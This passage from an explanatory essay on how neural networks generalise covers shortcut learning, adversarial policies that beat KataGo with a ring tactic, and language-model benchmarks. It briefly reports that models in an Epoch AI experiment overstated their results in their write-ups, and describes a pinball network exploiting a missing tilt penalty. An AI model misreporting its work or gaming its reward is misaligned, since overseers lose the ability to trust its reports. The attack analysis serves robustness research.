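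Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in diabetics performed similarly on camera types used in training but varied more on one that was not. The test on the new camera type had only 287 images, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

More training data helped a great deal. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger classifier, first trained on some 300 million images. It scored 55.5 per cent on the pixelated photographs and 52 per cent on the unusual ones, compared with ResNet-50's 26 per cent on the unusual ones. It handled a much wider range of images, and today's image models handle a much wider range still. But 30 copies of the larger classifier still varied far more on altered photographs than on ordinary ones, so a developer who needs a classifier to work under certain conditions has to test each copy under them.

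Underspecification leaves the choice between good and bad rules to chance. A shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, is worse because it makes the bad rule score higher. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so a classifier that ignored the ink would have done worse on the test.

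### The horse that could count

Computer scientists often call this the Clever Hans effect, a name that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces to animal psychology. Hans was a horse whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in Germany in the early 1900s. Von Osten might ask, "If the eighth of the month is a Tuesday ..." Hans would answer by tapping his hoof eleven times. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a vet and a circus manager, found no trickery.

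The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who asked the questions, whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see him. Hans gave 50 correct answers out of 56 when he could see the questioner and 2 out of 35 when he couldn't. He also failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Pfungst explained in *Clever Hans* that questioners unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and that Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed.

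Hans read people very skilfully and was reliable within his limits, but he was useless for arithmetic because somebody present had to know the answer already. The commission had asked whether anyone was cheating, and nobody was. Pfungst found the explanation by removing one possible cue at a time.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, looked for such cues in image classifiers. Their method starts with a classifier's score for a label such as "horse" and works backwards through the calculation, dividing the score among the parts that produced it until every pixel has a share. They display the shares as a heatmap.

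Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very well. Heatmaps showing which parts of a picture each classifier relied on highlighted the horse and rider for one, a deep neural network. For the other, an older kind of classifier based on "Fisher vectors", they often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older classifier's evidence for a horse largely disappeared. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Others had used the collection for years without noticing the tags. The test pictures had them too, so a classifier could score well by relying on them.

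The deep network also had a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so software padded the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue. The network used the blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps by hand and found it only with a program that sorted the heatmaps into groups.

Another network played a computer version of pinball better than people. Without using the flippers, it moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball ran back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real table would tilt and end the game. Whether this is cheating depends on what the programmers wanted. The network had mastered the game they gave it, but that game had no tilt penalty, a difference from real pinball that they had not thought important.

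### Pneumonia and the name of the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance as the chance that a classifier ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on scans from NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new scans from those two and 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

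The score of 0.931 overstated the network's skill at finding pneumonia. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai scans were labelled as pneumonia, but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without looking for disease, scores 0.861. A network can follow such a rule because scans contain clues to where they were taken, such as the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH scans. Identifying the hospital doesn't help when all the scans come from the same one. Tested on each hospital separately, the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so its skill at finding pneumonia was already limited before Indiana and did not collapse there.

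To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Score on new scans from the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

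As the hospital's identity became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network performed better at the hospitals it was trained on and generally worse at others. The gap disappeared when the hospitals had equal rates of the diagnosis.

Networks trained at one hospital also lost some accuracy at another. The Mount Sinai network fell from 0.802 to 0.717 on NIH scans, and the NIH network from 0.750 to 0.695 on Mount Sinai scans. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since Mount Sinai's counted a scan as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The hospitals then differ in which answers count as correct as well as in their mix of scans, so the simple bound no longer applies. Neither network did clearly worse in Indiana, but with only 39 cases of pneumonia there, Zech and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate loss.

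Testing at a new hospital does not expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many scans of collapsed lungs show one. A network that detects tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in a new patient who has no tube yet. The tube, the surgical ink and the questioner's posture all depend on somebody already knowing or suspecting the answer, so they don't help a user who needs the machine to find it.

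Developers repeated the mistake during the pandemic. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays were accurate on images from sources used in training but did poorly on images from new sources.

### Shortcuts in models that others build on

All these classifiers learned from labelled examples. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features of images or text without labels for any particular task. Developers then adapt the model to their own purpose, and the resulting system may inherit its shortcuts.

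Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues examined several such models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. They built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, which had learned by matching medical images with their captions. The detector averaged 88.6 per cent accuracy on scans with and without the disease. But the scans came from two collections, only one of which included COVID-19 patients. In that collection, the detector wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the patients without the disease. Heatmaps showed that PubMedCLIP treated scans of COVID-19 patients as similar partly because they had writing on them. Writing on an image helps a model match it with its caption, so the training task encouraged this shortcut.

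CLIP, the general-purpose model behind PubMedCLIP, also relied on writing in pictures. A classifier built on it identified types of truck with 85 per cent accuracy, which fell to 80.5 per cent when Kauffmann and colleagues put the same logo on every picture. After they removed the parts of the model that responded most to text, its accuracy on the pictures with the logo rose to 85 per cent.

Kauffmann and colleagues found a different problem in a program that inspects factory products by comparing photographs of them with pictures of faultless ones. It missed 4 per cent of defects at first, but 26 per cent after they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out fine speckle. The program had relied partly on the speckle to identify defects. Blurring the pictures beforehand removed nearly all of the increase in missed defects. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly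 Detection* (2020) had already reported such effects in every detector it covered.

These repairs take little effort and they work, but only after someone has found the shortcut. The truck classifier's loss was also modest. Most of what it had learned about trucks was sound, and only part of its success came from the shortcut.

### Superhuman Go programs and the ring

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. One of the strongest, KataGo, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible future moves.

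Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which they estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any person. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games with ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour. Yet the adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs.

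The attacking program won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. A human player would see the danger and save the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of Wang's colleagues, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would expect to beat anyone.

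The shift bound explains how such a strong player could have this weakness. Suppose that a ring of this kind arises in one self-play game in 10,000. Misjudging it every time would lower KataGo's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so training gave little reward for correcting the fault. An opponent who builds a ring in every game raises the share of games with a ring from 0.0001 to 1. The distance between the two mixes of games is then almost 1, so KataGo's record guarantees nothing about its results against that opponent.

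KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others against new adversaries.

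| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a new adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, against an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same, against an adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

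The defences made attacks harder, as the 4 per cent figure shows, and each defended program easily beat the attacks it had trained against. But nearly all the successful new attacks used rings again, with changes in size, position or the stones inside that hardly matter to a human defender. KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network judges a group's safety only from nearby stones, which would fail for large groups. The vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, also lost, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program's only opponent shares its blind spot and may never exploit it.

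### Does KataGo know Go?

KataGo never breaks the rule of capture, and it finds the capture of the ring if it searches far enough, but its network wrongly predicts which groups will survive. Whether KataGo knows Go depends on what knowing Go means. It chooses better moves than anyone in the games that people normally play, but it lacks the sense amateurs have of when stones are safe, which applies to any shape. It also beats professionals in positions that nobody has seen before, which would be hard to explain if its failure with the ring proved that it understood nothing, as Descartes would have concluded.

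People have blind spots too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we measure them. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that subtle image changes designed to mislead machines also influence human judgement. Nobody concluded that Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, didn't know chess when he overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz in 2006.

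Kramnik would not have lost the next hundred games in the same way, but the comparison is unfair because KataGo cannot learn between games unless somebody retrains it. The adversary could practise against a frozen copy indefinitely. No one has been able to practise against a human champion in this way, and doing so might well reveal an equally embarrassing weakness. But a novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, while KataGo's successors still lost to variations of it after training on many examples. People can usually state what fooled them and watch for it in other forms, and the defended programs showed little sign of this ability.

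The reply therefore rebuts the view that a single blind spot disproves knowledge, but it doesn't make KataGo's play safer to rely on. The flaw hardly affects a club player who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games, because ordinary opponents seldom build rings. But someone who bet on the 2022 version against strangers would have lost to anyone who had learned the trick.

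## Language models tested on unfamiliar problems, 2023 to 2026

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, distinguished skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. With enough practice games or stored knowledge, developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a single task, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. The distinction fits the contrast between KataGo, which is extremely skilful but learns slowly, and a novice who has to learn about the ring attack.

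On this view, a fair test uses problems that are new to both the system and its developers. Such problems are hard to find for large language models, whose training data covers much of what people have published, including most examinations and their answers. Researchers have therefore invented new puzzles, altered old problems, asked models to apply ideas they can define, and lengthened familiar puzzles.

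### New puzzles and new games

Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, began as a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The organisers keep the scoring puzzles secret.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was hard for machines until recently. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the hidden puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The best commercial model that December, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent, according to the foundation that runs the tests (ARC Prize, 2025). A year later, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams had passed 85 per cent and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had reached 91.25 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2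 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how such an entry works. Several copies of an open-source language model each write and test a small program that turns a puzzle's input grid into its output grid, and another copy checks their solutions and revises the answer.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the best score by a leading model was 0.51 per cent at launch and 7.78 per cent in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

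That figure depends on the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers between moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's reasoning and condenses it when it gets long.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
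| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent.

When its reasoning was preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. A language model now learns these games more efficiently than most people, by the measure closest to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

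Astra had an advantage over human players in actions, but it cost far more. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried and $5 for each one they completed, so a hundred games would have cost less than $2,000. Astra had also been trained on far more text than any person has read, and Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior knowledge into account. Because the games were hidden, Astra could not have memorised their solutions, but it could have practised on other games of the same kind. ARC Prize does not call Astra's result general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules, clear goals and "a tightly bounded scope and format".

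### Performance and competence

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.78 per cent may have reflected the test harness's settings rather than the inability to cope with novelty that it seemed to show. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, with no change to the model itself, completed all six levels once the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

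Linguists and psychologists distinguish performance, what somebody does on a particular occasion, from competence, what the person is able to do when nothing interferes. Someone who knows English well may lose track of a long sentence when tired. A player who had to forget most of his thoughts after every move would probably play badly too, and we would blame the forgetting. A low score therefore shows a lack of competence only if the tester can rule out such obstacles. A high score can also mislead, as it did when the horse Clever Hans gave right answers without any competence in arithmetic.

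People could use the distinction to excuse any failure unless it has a limit, and a reasonable one is that removing the obstacle must not also supply the missing ability. OpenAI's two settings only preserved what the model had already worked out. Zeng and colleagues' harness does more, because it has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games with this harness, but part of the credit belongs to the people who designed the procedure.

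Someone who relies on a system may not care how much of its performance comes from the model and how much from the harness. A company that deploys a model in a harness that discards the model's reasoning gets the version that scored 7.78 per cent. The model's underlying competence matters to that company only as a sign that better software might help.

### Altered school problems

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on school arithmetic problems that most of the models had probably seen in training. They turned 100 of the problems into templates, then made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, a set they called GSM-Symbolic. In a further test they added an irrelevant remark. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes an example in *Jagged Intelligence*, her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. The model has to work out how many kiwis Oliver has after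 he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The irrelevant remark is that "5 of them were a bit smaller than average".

The 2024 paper "GSM-Symbolic" tested language models on school arithmetic problems with irrelevant remarks added. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted five and gave 185. All the models did worse with such remarks. Accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, and by about 65 for the worst affected.

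The models probably use a shortcut. In school math problems, nearly every number is needed for the answer, and a phrase such as "but 5 of them" usually introduces a subtraction. A model that has learned to turn such phrases into operations will do well until a problem includes a number that isn't needed.

Children take the same shortcut. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them combined the numbers to give an age. Most of these children presumably knew that sheep do not determine a captain's age, but they also knew what kind of answer teachers normally want. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on their problems, so it is unknown how much less the remark about small kiwis would have misled a careful adult.

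The results for changed names and numbers are weaker evidence. The strongest models' scores fell only slightly, and chance alone produces differences of several points. A model that gets each question right 90 per cent of the time will usually score from 84 to 96 on a set of 100 questions. The drops caused by irrelevant remarks are much too large to be explained by chance.

These results are for models from 2024. The kiwi problem has since appeared in so many articles that a correct answer to it is no longer informative. Current models write long proofs that require them to pick out a few relevant facts from many, so an irrelevant remark probably no longer lowers their scores by 17 points, though only a new set of altered problems could confirm this.

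### Defining an idea and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask why an examination written for people should work for machines. Such examinations work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the mistake.

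Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if his interpretation is *f*\*. If a language model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does, it may answer the whole keystone correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Prince Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

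A child who gets 37 × 46 and 89 × 74 right almost certainly knows how to multiply. The same questions are useless for testing a program that might have the answers stored in a table, because the examiner chose them to catch the mistakes children make.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models for potemkins. They first asked the models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were right. For each concept a model defined correctly, they then asked it to recognise examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote a line that broke it, and then correctly answered that the line did not rhyme.

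The published failure rates are 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 each for writing and editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for recognising examples so that 1 would stand for guessing, which gives the right answer half the time on that task. The models got about 28 per cent of those questions wrong, fewer than the 40 per cent they got wrong in writing and editing.

A more serious problem is the lack of a human comparison. The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can use it, but teachers often meet students who can't, and Turing's oral examiner was looking for such students. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that no person who understood the concepts would make the errors shown in their paper. This is convincing for the rhyme, but less so for their psychology questions, which asked whether posts from an internet forum showed particular biases. Experts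 supplied the correct answers, and an ordinary person who could define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with some of those answers.

They also tried a stricter keystone, which required some correct uses of the concept as well as the definition. It helped only a little. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered all ten further questions correctly. A model with a 90 per cent chance of getting each question right would do that about 35 per cent of the time.

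Another of their experiments does not depend on comparing models with people. They asked each model for an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether what it had produced was an example. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about 32 per cent of the time. The rate was about 2 per cent for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, though they still did badly on a harder test of whether a model would accept its own answers to new questions. In that test, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

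A medical examination may be a fair test of students because those who pass can usually treat patients, but this connection has only been established for people. This point does not depend on the exact rates. The experiments show that the connection was unreliable for the models of 2024 and early 2025, but they cannot show whether it is reliable for current ones.

### Longer puzzles

Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, propose to define reasoning as the ability to still do well on problems that need more steps than any met in training. They argue that more training data cannot settle the matter, because someone can always set a longer problem.

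In the Tower of Hanoi, a pile of discs of different sizes sits on one of three pegs. The player must move the pile to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The method is the same for any *n*, so a tester can make the puzzle longer without changing how it is solved.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three similar puzzles. Ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest versions, and reasoning models did better on harder ones, but every model failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made no real difference. Shojaee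 and colleagues took these results as signs of a basic limit on the models' reasoning, and newspapers around the world reported that the models could not really think.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that a full answer to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 discs is a list of 32,767 moves. At five tokens (word fragments) per move, that takes about 164,000 tokens, but Apple's tests allowed only 64,000. When the same models could instead write a program that prints the moves, they nearly always succeeded. This shows that they had the method in some form, though they might have remembered a program, since many textbooks contain one. The output limit can't explain failures at around ten discs, where the answer has only 1,023 moves.

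The other objection concerned the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own is there too. Some of Apple's versions, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, have no solution, but the models still scored zero on them. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models had started failing on much smaller versions that do have solutions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both experiments. Given only river crossings with solutions, models handled more than 100 pairs. This is easier than it sounds, because with a boat for four, two pairs can always cross and one pair come back. But the models still went wrong in the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they had to give only a few moves at a time.

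### Why a cliff need not mean a missing ability

A sudden collapse in a model's accuracy can come from a small, steady error rate as well as from a limit on its ability. Suppose a model has learned the method for the Tower of Hanoi, gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake. One wrong move spoils the answer, so its chance of success is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of moves.

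| Discs | Moves | Chance of success at 99.9% per move | Chance of success at 99.99% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | less than one in a trillion | 3.8% |

The model is as accurate on each move with 12 discs as with 8, yet it usually succeeds with 8 and almost always fails with 12. Making a tenth as many mistakes would raise the number of discs at which it starts to fail by only about three. This could also explain why supplying the method did not help, since someone who already follows a method but sometimes makes mistakes gains nothing from hearing it again.

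If the failures come from slips, checking each move should prevent them. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant's AI laboratory solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They asked a small language model for one move at a time, giving it the current position and the method, and repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right 99.9 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a wrong move gets three votes ahead first only about once in a billion moves, and the chance of any error in the whole solution is about one in a thousand.

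This shows that a system can be reliable over a million steps even if the model inside it would fail after a few thousand. It also shows that a model's failure at ten discs is poor evidence of how well it can make the next move. It doesn't show that the model could have solved the puzzle alone, because people chose the method, split up the task and kept track of the position.

Slips do not explain every failure. The models Apple tested could make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed river crossings with much shorter solutions. Three pairs with a boat for two need only 11 crossings. A model with 99.9 per cent accuracy per step would complete all 11 about 99 times in 100. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* attributes the difference to search. A simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas the river crossing requires the solver to look ahead and reject moves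 that lead to dead ends. Familiarity may also matter, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

### Complexity limits in 2026

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Most models solved the easy levels, and average scores fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels. Doing well on one puzzle did not mean doing well on others. GPT-5 Pro was the best at logic problems, for example, but only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube.

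They reasoned that a model with a genuine method would get worse gradually, while one that relied on surface patterns would collapse. But the table above, calculated from a formula in their own paper, shows a model with a genuine method collapsing too. They also defined the threshold as the level at which success falls fastest, and any declining curve has such a point. Some failures may have had little to do with reasoning. Nearly every model failed even the easiest Sudoku, and the test rejected any answer that wasn't in a strict 81-character format.

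Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, examined whether the error rate per step stays constant. In their tasks the model must find a sequence of operations that turns one arrangement of items into another, and any mistake counts as failure. GPT-4o succeeded 78 per cent of the time when the shortest solution had 10 steps. At a constant error rate, that would fall to 47 per cent at 30 steps and 29 per cent at 50, but it fell to 34 per cent and less than 10 per cent. Guo and colleagues propose that the error at step *d* is ε₀ + γ*d*/*L*, where ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ sets how fast errors grow and *L* is the number of steps over which the model can keep track of its own earlier work. They think the model's attention to the current position weakens as its text gets longer.

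Longer solutions are also harder to find, so some of the extra failures may come from difficulty in searching rather than fading attention. All twelve models dropped below 50 per cent accuracy at between 19 and 31 steps, and further training on ideal solutions added less than three percentage points. Letting them run programs raised their accuracy on one set of puzzles from between 17 and 42 per cent to between 76 and 94 per cent. Guo and colleagues apply the limit only to tasks that require exact tracking of a changing state and make no such prediction for conversation or summaries.

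Samiei and colleagues say that people can multiply numbers of any length reliably "given sufficient attention and working memory", whereas language models can't when they rely on internal computation alone. They are judging people by what they could do under ideal conditions, but models by what they actually do. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head. Many people can do it with pencil and paper, and a language model can do it with a program.

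### Proofs and a training method

Mathematical results from 2026 are evidence against the view that language models only repeat stored answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s. The conjecture states that in any network of points and lines where no single line is the only connection between two parts, one can choose closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

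No table could have held these proofs, because nobody had written them. Blind trial and error could not have found them either, because even a 30-symbol alphabet allows about 10^1477 texts of 1,000 characters, far more than any computer could check. The models must therefore have learned something general about which steps are likely to lead to a proof. They may still have combined techniques from papers they had read, as mathematicians also do. The second proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because Alpöge contributed to it.

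GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month that OpenAI credited it with solving open problems in mathematics. This combination would be unexpected in a person. The two harness settings narrowed the gap, but other gaps remained.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, asked models to invent a better way of training AI systems and compared their results with a recent method by human researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, they achieved 15 per cent and 2 per cent of its improvement, respectively, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, although they had encountered it in training. Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's tasks. Hong (2026),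 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The contrast is real, but the choice of examples exaggerates it. People picked out the proofs because they were impressive, and we hear little about the problems the same models failed to solve. Epoch AI likewise picked out the training method after it had succeeded, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched it either. A fairer comparison would give people and machines the same unsolved problems and count all the failures.

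### Explanations of uneven ability

Researchers call this pattern jaggedness, a word that spread after a 2023 experiment with management consultants. A jagged system is strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find similar or easier. Mitchell points out that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at related tasks, but that this does not hold for AI. Employers and examiners rely on such predictions when they judge a person by a short test.

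She suggests that the cause is how the models learn. People explore the world with bodies and care about what happens to them, while language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. She also blames tests that count only right answers and whose questions may have been in the training data. The altered school problems and the shortcuts in medical scans support her second point well. Her first is harder to reconcile with later results. GPT-6 Astra has no body, but it explored unfamiliar games with fewer wasted actions than most people. The lack of a body also doesn't explain why a model that could do advanced mathematics made a mistake on a problem that mentioned small kiwis.

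In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) applies an idea from robotics to office work. Engineers can train a robot to walk in a simulation because the floor, as one of them put it, "doesn't do anything". Hammering a nail is harder to learn in simulation, because small errors in the simulated forces between hand and hammer can teach the robot a technique that fails with a real hammer. Lee argues that office tasks differ in the same way. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof exactly, so models can practise both millions of times and apply what they learn to real tasks. Nobody can simulate a client, a jury or a class of students nearly as well.

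Lee's account explains the success in mathematics without assuming that the models are good or bad at thinking in general. KataGo complicates this account, because Go is very easy to simulate, yet the program was still vulnerable to the ring attack after millions of practice games. Even when a simulation follows the rules exactly, practice in it may not cover every situation an opponent might create.

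Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a related distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. Verification and simulation often go together, since both let developers reward a model automatically, but a task can allow one without the other. Epoch AI's training task was verifiable because its result could be measured, but each attempt required a costly experiment, so a model cannot practise it millions of times. The outcome on that task fits Lee's version of the distinction better.

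Both versions imply that weaknesses on checkable tasks should disappear quickly once developers work on them, and that weaknesses on open-ended tasks should last longer. Results on ARC-AGI-3 support the first prediction. The leading models' scores on the standard harness rose from less than 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent in about six months. According to Faisal, the next ARC test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas rather than the use of known ones, so it should test the second prediction.

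If these explanations are right, models are most capable where a user least needs to know how they work. A mathematician who has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, doesn't need to know whether the model understood it. Someone who asks the same model for a research report has no such check, and in Epoch AI's experiment the reports overstated what the models had achieved.

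## What trained networks learn inside: stored answers, rules of thumb or general methods, 2022 to 2026

Someone who can't check a model's answers may still be able to examine how the model produced them. Block held that intelligence depends on this inner process. Engineers also have reason to study it, because it affects how well the model generalises. Researchers can record every number inside a trained network, change some of them and see what happens to the output, though nobody can read the network's rules as McCarthy read MYCIN's. This research, called mechanistic interpretability, has gone furthest with small networks that learn about a world the researchers know completely.

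### From stored answers to a general method

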